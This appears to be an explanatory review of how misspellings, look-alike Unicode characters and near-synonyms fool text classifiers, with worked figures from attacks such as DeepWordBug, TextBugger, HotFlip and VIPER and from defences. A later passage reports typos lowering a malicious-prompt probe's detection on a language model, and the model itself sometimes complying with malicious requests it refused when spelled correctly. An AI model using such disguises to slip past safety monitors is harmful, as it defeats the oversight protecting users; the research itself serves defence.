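# Misspellings and look-alike words as a weakness of text classifiers, and filters that flag words out of context

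## How a text classifier reads, and four ways its input can change

A text classifier is a computer model that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social networks use them to find abuse. Researchers like to test them on film reviews, where the labels are "positive" and "negative" and anyone can check the answer. A well-known weakness of these models is that changing a letter or two in a text can sometimes change its label, even though a human reader would notice only a typo, or nothing at all, and would label the text as before. An input altered on purpose to have this effect is called an adversarial example.

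People were disguising words to fool text classifiers before today's models existed. In the early 2000s, email filters learned to score a message by the words in it, and spammers began to disguise the words that gave them away. Later, people on social media began to misspell abusive words so that moderation tools would miss them. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) describe both uses in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*. They add that researchers paid little attention to misspellings before about 2010, when most of the text they worked with was fairly well edited. Research in 2013 showed that small, well-chosen changes to an image could fool a neural image classifier, according to TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (TextAttack is an open-source library for running such attacks on text). From 2017 on, researchers applied the idea to neural text classifiers.

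### From characters to a label

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its attacks with a line from a film review: "Old-form moviemaking at its best." A computer stores this line as a row of character codes. A program called a tokenizer cuts the row into tokens, the units the model reads. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte, which is one of the 256 values computers use to store text.

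Every token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row in a large table, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*. This row is the token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers in a typical model, which training has adjusted to be useful. After this step the model no longer has the letters, so if "best" is a single token, the model has only the row for "best" and not b, e, s and t.

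The network then combines the embeddings into one score per label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In an invented example, the review line scores 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁻¹ about 0.37, the probabilities are 95% positive and 5% negative. Replacing the row of numbers for "best" with a different row changes the scores. If they become 0.4 for "positive" and 0.6 for "negative", the probabilities become 45% and 55%, and the label changes to "negative". "Best" is the only word of open praise in the line, so the scores probably depend heavily on its row.

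### Where the tokenizer cuts

The oldest method gives each word its own token. The vocabulary is finite, so any word outside it is replaced by a single "unknown" token. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), in *Between words and characters*, describe how developers also replaced rare words in the training text with this token, so that the model would have an embedding for it. The model therefore receives the same token for "beuatiful", an unusual surname and a random string of letters.

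Most current models use subwords instead. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates the most popular method, byte pair encoding, with a text that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The method starts from single letters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours. U and g appear together 20 times, so "ug" becomes the first new token, and "un", which appears 16 times, becomes the second. After these two steps, "hug" is split into h + ug, but the typo "hgu" is split into three single letters because it doesn't contain the pair "ug". GPT-2, an early large language model, uses 50,000 such joins, enough to keep common words whole, but rare strings still get split into pieces. Because the joins depend on frequency, a tokenizer built from web pages full of "teh" may well give that typo its own token, as Altıntaş and colleagues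 point out.

Character-level and byte-level models split text into single characters or bytes. They never need an unknown token, but they produce longer sequences. In the TokSuite comparison, the byte-level model ByT5 uses 4.4 tokens per English word, while most of the other tokenizers use between 1.1 and 1.5. The subword and byte-level splits below, for "doctor" and the mistyped "doctro", also come from TokSuite. The word-level row assumes an ordinary dictionary of correctly spelled words.

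| Model | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | doctor | unknown token |
| Multilingual BERT (subwords) | doctor | doc + tro |
| GPT-2 (subwords) | doctor | doct + ro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

Subword tokenization has not completely eliminated the unknown token. Most of the tokenizers in that comparison fall back on bytes when a character is missing from their vocabulary, but multilingual BERT's does not. It turns the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into the unknown token, while it splits the misspelling "inekin" into two usable pieces.

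The pieces of a broken word can cause problems. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but doubling an s splits it into "ass" and "sembly". The second piece is rare in the training data, so the model has learned little about it. An abuse filter has presumably learned to associate the first with abuse. The problem is which tokens the model receives, since a typo adds few of them. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared 110 pairs of prompts, with and without a typo in one word, and found that GPT-2's tokenizer produced only 1.08 times as many tokens on average for the version with the typo.

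The embedding table doesn't record that two strings split into different tokens are the same word, so the model has to learn this from examples. Even without typos, it has many variants to learn. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 22 distinct GPT-4 tokens across a handful of ways to write "strawberry" that differ in capitals, spaces and surrounding symbols. Common variants appear often enough in training for the model to learn the connection, but a misspelling that nobody has typed before won't have appeared at all.

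### Four changes to one word

Now change the last word of the review line.

A person who sees "bset", a non-word misspelling of "best", recognizes a typo and reads on. A word-level model gets the unknown token. A subword model usually gets two or three fragments, none of which has much to do with praise. A character-level model gets the right four letters with two out of order, which is a much smaller disturbance, but it must still have learned to ignore the swap.

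A look-alike character can change the input without the reader noticing. In most fonts, for example, the Latin e in "best" looks identical to a Cyrillic letter. The computer stores the Latin letter as one byte, 65 in the hexadecimal notation that Waterloo NLP's lecture slides use, and the Cyrillic letter as two, D0 and B5. If the Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin one, a word-level model without a clean-up step gets the unknown token, a subword tokenizer has to split the word around the Cyrillic letter, and a byte-level model gets different bytes. An accented é is a milder case because the reader can see the accent.

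Zhou and colleagues' examples include "beast" and "bets", two look-alike words for "best". A reader takes either one for a typo and mentally corrects it. The model receives a real word with a well-trained embedding, but the embedding represents the wrong meaning. There is no word fragment or unknown token to show the error, so only the neighbouring words suggest it. Zhou and colleagues class these two changes as character-level attacks, an insertion and a swap, so their character-level results mix real words with non-words. Look-alike words can mislead a model even when they have their own tokens, as "week" and "weak" do. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 language models answered incorrectly.

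The last change replaces "best" with a synonym, "finest". The reader sees a different word but the same opinion. The model again gets a whole, familiar token, and usually one whose embedding lies near that of "best", because training tends to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Attack programs often take a word's nearest neighbours as its synonyms, but many of these are not synonyms. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, note that "fast" and "slow" are also neighbours, as are "English" and "Australian". Zhou and colleagues drew replacements from the ten nearest words, and their printed example replaces "best" with "way", giving "Old-form moviemaking at its way", which does not preserve the original meaning.

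### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example is interesting only if the altered text stays the same as the original in some important sense. TextAttack's page argues that two texts, unlike two images, can never be truly indistinguishable unless they are identical. The Cyrillic e is a fair counterexample, at least for the human eye, but the point holds for most changes and has led researchers to two standards: visual similarity, which requires the altered text to look almost like the original, and semantic similarity, which requires it to mean the same.

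The usual measure for the visual standard is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A small table is enough to compute it, with each cell holding the distance between the start of one word, down to that row, and the start of the other, across to that column. Each cell's value is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above to the left, plus 1 only if the two letters differ (a substitution).

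| | (empty) | b | e | a | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| s | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| t | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell shows that "best" and "beast" are 1 edit apart. "Bets" and "bset" are each 2 edits from "best", or 1 if swapping two neighbouring letters counts as a single edit, as it does in some versions of the measure. "Finest" and "worst" are both 3 edits away, so edit distance does not reflect meaning. It also reflects appearance only loosely, since the invisible change to a Cyrillic letter counts as 1 edit, the same as changing "best" to "bxst".

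Look-alike words can meet the visual standard but fail the semantic one. "Beast", for example, looks like the word it replaces but has a different literal meaning, and it counts as an adversarial example only because readers correct it. Sometimes readers have no reason to correct the change, as when one letter turns "I would not watch it again" into "I would now watch it again", and a complaint becomes a recommendation. A reader would change the label too, so a classifier that did the same would be right. An experiment that scores such a case as a successful attack makes the classifier look worse than it is, so it matters whether anyone showed the altered texts to people.

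### Accidents and searches

A typo can fall on any word, whether or not the classifier relies on it. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who ran an automatic misspelling tool over news articles and newsgroup posts and found that errors in up to 40% of the words hurt older, word-counting classifiers less than expected. They reasoned that most of the damaged words carried little information about the topic and that plenty of informative words remained. Some newer systems also tolerate accidental misspellings fairly well. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews tests of several large language models on misspelled text and reports that GPT-4 was the most resilient, not far from human readers.

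An attacker who can send texts to the classifier and see its answers can find out which words the label depends on and change those, rather than placing errors at random. Roth and colleagues call this importance ranking, and it keeps the number of changes low. Repeated attempts also help. For each test review, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions and kept one that flipped the prediction or, if none did, the one that left the classifier least confident. If a single random change flips the label 2% of the time and the 50 tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A classifier that withstands most random typos can therefore still fail often against an attacker who makes the same kind of error.

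### The measures

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly both before and after an attack. In TextAttack's worked example, the classifier labelled 157 of 200 film reviews correctly before the attack and 29 of those correctly after it, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%. The attack success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%. Its denominator is 157 because attackers only target texts that the classifier already labels correctly.

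Defences that try to detect altered texts need other performance measures. For example, a detector might examine 100 altered and 900 unaltered texts, and flag 80 of the altered ones and 45 of the unaltered ones.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really were altered, here 80 of 125, or 64%.
- Recall is the share of altered texts that the detector flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%.
- F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here about 71%, and it stays low if either of the two is low.
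- The false-positive rate is the share of unaltered texts that the detector wrongly flagged, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

Some researchers count words where this example counts texts. Zhou and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for individual words, but no false-positive rate. Reviews in their longer dataset average 262 words, so even a detector that wrongly flags only 1 word in 100 would flag two or three words in a typical unaltered review.

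## Misspellings that form no word: why one letter can flip a prediction

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a positive film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". When two letters are swapped so that "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful", the classifier's prediction changes from positive to negative.

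The prediction may have flipped because the misspelling removed one of the line's only two words of clear praise, "triumph" and "beautiful". "Relentless", "downbeat" and "darkness" would fit a bad review just as well. A word-level model receives only the unknown token for "beuatiful", so the gloomy words can outweigh "triumph".

A misspelling can also add misleading evidence, because even a meaningless string has embeddings that affect the scores. In the same example, deleting the o from "downbeat" makes the label negative too. Losing a gloomy word should, if anything, make a review look more positive, so lost evidence is a poor explanation for this flip. The classifier may have learned to associate the unknown token, or the fragments of "dwnbeat", with negative reviews.

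### Finding the words that matter

Misspelling words at random rarely changes a classifier's prediction. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) altered a random 10% of the words in film reviews and flipped between 0.8% and 2.7% of the labels, depending on the classifier and the collection of reviews. Attackers do far better if they first rank the words by importance.

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, describe a program called DeepWordBug that does this without any knowledge of the classifier's internal workings. It sends texts to the classifier and uses the scores that come back. In the simplest version, it replaces one word at a time with the unknown token and records how far the score F for the original label falls:

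influence of word i = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "Old-form moviemaking at its best" is positive. If its confidence falls to 45% without "best" and to 94% without "its", the drops give the words influence scores of 0.50 and 0.01, so the program misspells "best" first. Two other scores suit networks that process a text word by word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", one compares the classifier's scores for "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my". The other compares its scores for "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant".

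DeepWordBug then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a letter in the top-ranked words. The choice of edit hardly matters against a word-level classifier, because an altered long word almost always falls outside the vocabulary. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, and a typical dictionary has at most about 50,000 words. Gao and colleagues varied the vocabulary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words and found little difference.

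They tested the program on eight collections of texts, including news items, product reviews and emails, and allowed up to 30 single-character edits per text. With the best ranking, a word-level classifier lost 68% of its accuracy on average, which would take a classifier from 90% to about 29%. With randomly chosen words, it lost 7%. On the emails, where the task was to detect spam, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8%.

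Thirty edits is a large allowance, though. The emails averaged 190 words, so about one word in six changed, but the news items averaged only 41 words, so 30 edits can damage nearly three quarters of an average item's words. Readers might well struggle to understand the result. Random edits with the same allowance lowered accuracy on the news items only from 90.5% to 89.3%, which is hard to reconcile with damage to most of the words.

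Li and colleagues' program, TextBugger, needs far fewer changes. It scores each sentence separately and starts with the one that most strongly supports the label. It removes each word in that sentence in turn and measures how much the classifier's confidence in the label drops. It then tries five alterations of the most influential word, keeps the one that lowers confidence most, and moves to the next word until the label flips or the text's meaning has changed too much.

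On long film reviews, TextBugger had a success rate of 100% against Amazon's sentiment service while changing only 1.2% of the words, or two or three words in a review of average length. Its success rate was 70.1% against Google's sentiment service and 60.1% against Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abusive comments. These figures are for the 2018 versions of the services, and the companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem in their next versions. TextBugger's five alterations include look-alike characters and words of similar meaning, so the figures cover more than misspellings. Against Amazon's service, however, the program mostly inserted a space into a word, splitting it into two strings.

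### Trying every letter

Pruthi and colleagues allowed their attacker only one or two edits per review but let it search much more thoroughly. It could swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. It had to leave the first and last letters of every word in place, and it could not edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters. For the one-edit attack, it tried every permitted change until one flipped the label. For the two-edit attack, it kept the single edit that left the classifier least confident and then tried every permitted change to the remaining words. It didn't try every pair of edits, so a complete search might have reduced accuracy further.

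They attacked four classifiers trained on short film reviews. Three were small networks that read whole words, single characters or both. The fourth was BERT, a larger language model that reads subwords and had been trained on a large amount of general text before the reviews.

| Classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
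| Character-level | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT (subwords) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT was the most accurate classifier on clean reviews, but it was less accurate than the simple word-level network after a well-chosen one-letter edit. The word-level network kept about three quarters of its accuracy after one edit, while BERT kept half and the character-level network slightly less than half. In paraphrase detection, BERT's accuracy on 200 sentence pairs fell from 89% to 60% with one edit and to 31% with two.

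Pruthi and colleagues compare such results with random guessing, which would score 50% on the reviews. Accuracy under attack can go well below that, because the attacker needs only one wrong answer among hundreds of attempts. Their definition makes this explicit. If A(s) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may make of a text s, and y is the correct label, then

accuracy under attack = average over all texts s of the minimum, over every s′ in A(s), of [C(s′) = y]

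The bracket equals 1 if the classifier C labels s′ correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a text counts as correct only if the classifier labels every permitted version correctly, so each additional version it can tell apart from the others gives it another chance to fail.

This explains why the models that read smaller units did worse, although one might expect them to recognize a damaged word from its remaining letters. The word "beautiful", for example, has seven inner letters. An attacker can swap neighbouring inner letters in 6 ways and delete an inner letter in 7. Inserting any of 26 lower-case letters into any of 8 gaps gives 208 more strings, or 201 without the 7 duplicates, which arise because an extra t, for example, produces the same string whether it goes before or after the existing t. Replacing an inner letter with a neighbouring key adds about 30 more, depending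 on which keys count as neighbours.

A word-level model turns nearly all of these strings into the same unknown token, so the attacker has effectively one option for this word, plus the occasional typo common enough to be in the vocabulary. A character-level model receives a different input each time, and a subword model usually does too. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, as in the earlier example, at least one of 244 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. This overstates the effect because real attempts on the same word are not independent, but the results for each type of edit follow the count closely.

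| Permitted edit | Distinct strings for "beautiful" | BERT after one edit | Word-level model after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 6 | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Deletion | 7 | 59.2% | 63.7% |
| Neighbouring key | about 30 | 54.3% | 60.2% |
| Insertion | 201 | 46.2% | 60.0% |

BERT's accuracy falls by 18 points from the top row to the bottom one, while the word-level model's falls by only 4. An inserted letter does much more harm to BERT than a swap, which would have no obvious explanation if misspellings fooled BERT simply because it couldn't recognize damaged words. Pruthi and colleagues later based a measure, sensitivity, on the number of distinct inputs, and they use it to judge spelling correctors.

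DeepWordBug produced the opposite ranking. Gao and colleagues' character-level network lost 48% of its accuracy on average, while their word-level network lost 68%. The rankings probably differ because the two attacks follow different rules. DeepWordBug misspells up to 30 words without testing alternative spellings. A word-level model loses each misspelled word entirely, but a character-level model keeps most of the letters. Pruthi and colleagues' attacker makes one edit but tries every spelling. The safer kind of model therefore depends on whether the attacker can damage many words or make many attempts.

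A further weakness of character-level models is that they compute an embedding for any string, and the embedding of a misspelling may lie close to that of an unrelated word. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) looked up the nearest neighbours of several misspelled words in such a model. The neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the five nearest. They chose these words as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

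HotFlip itself is an attack for someone who has a complete copy of the classifier. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label. The mathematics of training also provides the slope of the loss for every possible character at every position. If J is the loss, replacing character a with character b at a given position should raise it by roughly

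∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

One calculation gives an estimate for every possible replacement, so the attacker doesn't have to test them one by one. The program then adds further edits to the ten most promising combinations.

Ebrahimi and colleagues rejected any change that produced a word in the vocabulary, so HotFlip tests only misspellings that form no word. It succeeded on 98% of the news items in their test set. In a related run, it changed about one character in 24 on average, but changing a single character was sometimes enough. When the last letter of "mood" became a capital P, the classifier's label for an item about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township changed from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95% confidence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added altered texts to the training data, HotFlip's success rate fell to 69%, so the model can learn to tolerate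 some of these changes but far from all.

### Whether readers keep the original label

Pruthi and colleagues left the first and last letters of each word unchanged because research on reading found that people can understand text with jumbled inner letters as long as the outer letters stay in place. They cite Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis and a 2003 web page by Matt Davis.

They also showed people 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier and 50 unaltered ones. The readers found the original sentiment in 48 of the altered reviews and agreed with the label on 49 of the unaltered ones. A difference of one review means little in a sample this small, and the true share of altered reviews that keep their sentiment could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%.

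Larger checks gave similar results. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 600 news items, half of them altered, and the workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones. In Li and colleagues' study, 297 people gave the expected label to 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they found 30% of the errors that TextBugger had added and 38% of the errors already in the texts, so the added ones were, if anything, a little harder to notice.

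All three checks recorded labels rather than reading times. A reader can take longer to reach the right label, so the results don't show that misspelled text is as easy to read as correct text. But a spammer or an abusive commenter loses little if readers are slightly slower, as long as the message gets past the filter.

### Ordinary typos and large language models

These attacks date from 2018 and 2019 and targeted small networks or BERT. The large language models that have since taken over much of this work learned from enormous amounts of text containing typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 openly available models handle typos that were not chosen to mislead them.

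The program MulTypo imitates typing errors on the usual keyboard for each of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that different hands would type. It puts more errors in longer words, as real typists do, and leaves numbers intact so that an arithmetic problem keeps its answer. In nearly every language, people found MulTypo's errors more natural than randomly placed ones. English speakers, for instance, judged an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, but fewer than 5 out of 15 sentences with random errors.

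With one typo for every ten words, the models' average score across five tasks fell by between 4% and 10%. In the Gemma family, the smallest model lost 9.9% and the largest 3.7%, but size didn't help consistently in the Qwen family. The task closest to ordinary text classification was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the Qwen models' performance on it hardly changed at this rate of typos. Typos lowered scores on mathematical word problems more. The Qwen models' score on these fell from about 40 to about 27 with seven typos for every ten words.

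Realistic typos generally did less harm than random ones. With four typos for every ten words, a mid-sized Gemma model scored 42.7 on mathematical problems with MulTypo's realistic errors and 26.0 with random errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had already seen similar typos in their training data, which fits the earlier observation that a frequent typo such as "teh" can get its own token. But on the three-label task, the two kinds of error had nearly the same effect at this rate, so familiarity can't explain all the results.

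Results also differ between languages. With one typo for every ten words, the Gemma models' average score in English rose from 56.4 to 57.5, which is probably noise. In Russian it fell from 57.3 to 50.5, and in Bengali from 47.3 to 42.3. Tests in English alone would therefore make a multilingual filter look more reliable than it is.

A model can also answer a misspelled question correctly while a detector attached to it misclassifies the question. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state instead of the text. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, and later layers use these lists to work out the answer. A common type of probe reads one layer's list for the last token of the user's message and labels the message harmless or malicious.

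David and colleagues compared the lists for the same prompt with and without a typo. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The typo barely changed the arrow's length but rotated it by 43 to 56 degrees on average at the misspelled token. Rotating an arrow of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), which is 0.73R for 43 degrees and 0.94R for 56 degrees. By comparison, the arrows at the end of different prompts were only about 35 degrees apart. The pattern was the same in all three models they tested, versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

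The disturbance also fades quickly, to below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens of the typo. Such a model can evidently recover the intended word from context, at least when typos are rare. When David and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", it replied that they probably meant France and answered Paris, even though its internal state at the end of the question had turned by 44 degrees.

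Typos often make the tokenizer break a word into unusual pieces, but this can't fully explain the rotation, because David and colleagues measured it only with typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged. A one-token word, for example, became a different single token.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, kept the text the same but changed where the tokenizer split it, for example by giving the model "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". In OLMo-2, the effect of the unusual splits on the model's internal state shrank during training in every layer they examined except the last, although it never disappeared. The model could still solve programming and mathematics problems with the unusual splits, but not always the same ones it solved with the normal splits. It failed some of those and solved some that it had failed before.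 So large models can learn to put an oddly split word back together when all its letters are correct. A typo is harder because the pieces no longer add up to the intended word. Smaller classifiers such as BERT may depend more on the usual splits.

Even a brief disturbance can affect a probe that reads only one token, if it reaches that token. David and colleagues tested such a probe on Llama with messages averaging 3.3 small errors, such as a mistyped last word, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark. Most of the errors were near the end of the message, where the probe reads. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe detected 97.4% of the malicious messages without these errors and 85.4% with them, so the share it missed rose more than fivefold. The test did not hold the number of tokens constant, so words being split into more tokens may have contributed to the drop.

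A more complex probe at the same token lost just as much, which suggests that the problem is where the probe reads. David and colleagues fix this by adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message. The probe reads the model's state at the end of that text, where the disturbance from the typos has mostly faded. The system then discards the added text, and the model answers the original message. After they retrained the probe to read at this point, it detected 99.3% of malicious messages without typos and 98.7% of those with them. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request.

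The alternatives were less reliable. Retraining the original probe on messages with typos raised detection to only 93.8%. Probes that combined the states from the whole message lost half a point or less to errors near the end, but some lost much more when errors were spread throughout. One that averaged over all tokens lost 17 points when every second word contained a typo, compared with 7 points for the original single-token probe. With that many typos, the language model itself sometimes complied with a malicious request that it had refused when the spelling was correct.

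David and colleagues applied the same recipe of errors to every message and did not search for the most damaging typo, as TextBugger would. Their results for the repaired probe therefore apply to careless typists and to attackers who make no special effort. Unfamiliar kinds of message remain a much bigger problem for the probe than typos. Even without added errors, the original probe detected only 39% of malicious messages at a 1% false-positive rate on message collections it had not seen in training. The repaired probe detected 47%.

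## Look-alike characters and models that read shapes

A misspelling such as "bset" still uses familiar characters, but a look-alike character gives the model a code that was rare or absent in its training data, even though the word looks the same to a reader. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (Liu, Jiang and Wu, 2020) describes the simplest outcome, in which a character-level classifier turned any character outside its fixed list into a row of zeros, so the model received a blank in place of each disguised letter.

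A longer list of characters doesn't fix this. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) extended ELMo, a language model that builds word embeddings from characters, to cover 30,000 characters. After training, the character with the embedding most similar to that of "e" was é, but the other close matches included several Chinese characters, a capital T and a square-root sign. Training adjusts a character's embedding only when the character appears in the text, so the embeddings of rare characters stay close to their random starting values.

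### Measuring likeness

Eger and colleagues used three measures of how alike two characters look. The first compares pictures. A program draws each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and writes the brightness values in one row of 576 numbers. It then compares two rows a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₇₆b₅₇₆) / (length of a × length of b)

If inked pixels have positive values and blank pixels are zero, identical pictures score 1 and pictures that share no inked pixels score 0.

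The second measure compares characters by name instead of by picture, using the official names in Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code. "Latin small letter a with grave" counts as a neighbour of "Latin small letter a" because both names contain the same letter in the same case. The third is a hand-made list that gives each of the 52 upper-case and lower-case English letters one accented version.

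On average, the first two measures share only four or five of the 20 neighbours they each give for a character. The pixel measure pairs different letters, such as h and b, because they have similar outlines. The name measure includes the Cyrillic letter for the sound "i", which looks like a mirror image of N.

Liu and colleagues note that the pixel measure can also miss the same shape drawn smaller or higher up, because the inked pixels no longer line up. They trained an image classifier on 320 pictures of each of 4,378 characters, in different fonts, sizes and rotations, and compared characters by the features it had learned. Three volunteers then picked out the replacements that looked like the original letters. They accepted 697 for the 52 letters, about 13 per letter, compared with 572, or 11 per letter, from the pixel measure.

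### VIPER

Eger and colleagues built an attack program called VIPER, short for "visual perturber". It replaces each character in a text with probability p, choosing the replacement from up to 20 neighbours under one of the three measures. It does not query the classifier, so it does not target the words that matter most to the classification.

Six people with native or near-native English tried to type out the original sentences from disguised ones. They copied 75% of sentences with simple accents perfectly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences, so the accents made practically no difference. Pixel neighbours and name neighbours caused more errors as more characters were replaced, and pixel neighbours were harder to read. Even with 80% of characters replaced, people recovered at least 93% of characters in every condition. At that lowest rate, they would get every letter of a five-letter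 word right only about 70% of the time (0.93⁵), if errors were independent.

The software did much worse when Eger and colleagues tested it on four tasks: turning spelling into pronunciation, labelling words by part of speech, grouping words into phrases, and detecting toxic comments. Performance fell by as much as 82% in tasks such as phrase grouping. Replacing 10% of characters reduced the pronunciation system's performance by 40%, and replacing 40% of characters left all three word-labelling systems below 60% of their original accuracy.

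Toxic comment detection declined the least, and its score fell by 30% only when VIPER replaced 90% of characters. But that score was AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. If the score started near 1, a 30% drop removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

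Even with only 10% of characters replaced, 24.1% of toxic comments received a lower total toxicity score, though a filter might still have caught some of them. In 55% of these cases, VIPER had by chance altered one of the words on Eger and colleagues' list of 20 offensive words. An attacker who targeted such words would presumably do better.

The simple accents hurt the systems almost exactly as much as the stranger name neighbours did, even though people found the accents far easier to read. A model without information about shapes treats ê as no closer to e than any other rare character is.

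Newer models had the same weakness. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, with ten kinds of character-level change. Substituting look-alike characters and inserting symbols between letters did the most damage. Even at the mildest setting, which altered a fifth of the characters in a fifth of the words (about 4% of all characters), RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90% to below 55%. Eger and Benz attribute this partly to the tokenizer, which splits the text at unfamiliar characters. The extra tokens can push a text past the model's maximum length, so the model never receives the end of it.

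### Three shields

Eger and colleagues tried three defences. Adversarial training replaces 20% of the characters in the training texts with look-alikes, so that the model learns to handle them. Visual character embeddings replace the learned vector for each character with the 576 pixel values of its image, so that characters with similar shapes start with similar values. Rule-based recovery does not change the model, but replaces every non-standard character in the text with the standard one whose image is most similar.

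When half of the characters were replaced by name neighbours, adversarial training restored 17 points in phrase grouping and 12 in word labelling, measured as a percentage of the original score. Visual embeddings alone helped greatly with pronunciation but slightly worsened both word-level tasks. Combining the two restored about 20 points in word labelling, more than either did alone. Eger and colleagues suspect that ELMo's many later layers dilute the visual information unless training rewards the model for using it.

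Rule-based recovery almost completely undid the simple accents. It was less reliable with name neighbours, where the combined shield did better on every task except toxic comment detection. The difference shows in the two methods' scores for one abusive comment, summed over six categories of abuse, for which the correct total is 4.

| Shield | Unaltered | Simple accent | Name neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
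| None | 3.29 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial training | 3.16 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Visual embeddings | 2.93 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Both | 3.11 | 2.05 | 3.16 |
| Rule-based recovery | 3.57 | 3.57 | 1.69 |

No shield made the systems as robust as people. Even with the combined shield, phrase grouping stayed below 60% of its original score when 90% of characters were replaced.

The benefit of training also depends on how closely the test data resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues object that the pixel neighbours used in training overlap with the name neighbours used in the test, so a model may have already been trained on some of the test replacements. They kept the two sets apart and trained a classifier with a small image-reading network in front of it. It was as accurate as the ordinary classifier on clean text and more robust to disguised text, and adversarial training helped further. But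 raw pixel values worked about as well as the image-reading network. Liu and colleagues suggest that, with at most 20 replacements per letter, the model memorizes individual characters instead of learning what makes two shapes alike.

Training on other kinds of altered text can still help. When Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on every kind of change except look-alike characters, its score on toxic comments disguised with those characters rose by 8 points at the mildest level of disguise and 29 at the strongest.

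### Disguises on Facebook

In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) studied the ways people actually disguise text. Most of the team worked at Facebook, which wanted to detect "engagement bait", posts that beg for likes, comments or shares. The team compiled ten kinds of disguise from earlier research and public Facebook posts, and assigned a defence to each.

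| Disguise | Defence |
|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | Unicode canonicalization |
| Several characters that together resemble one letter | Unicode canonicalization |
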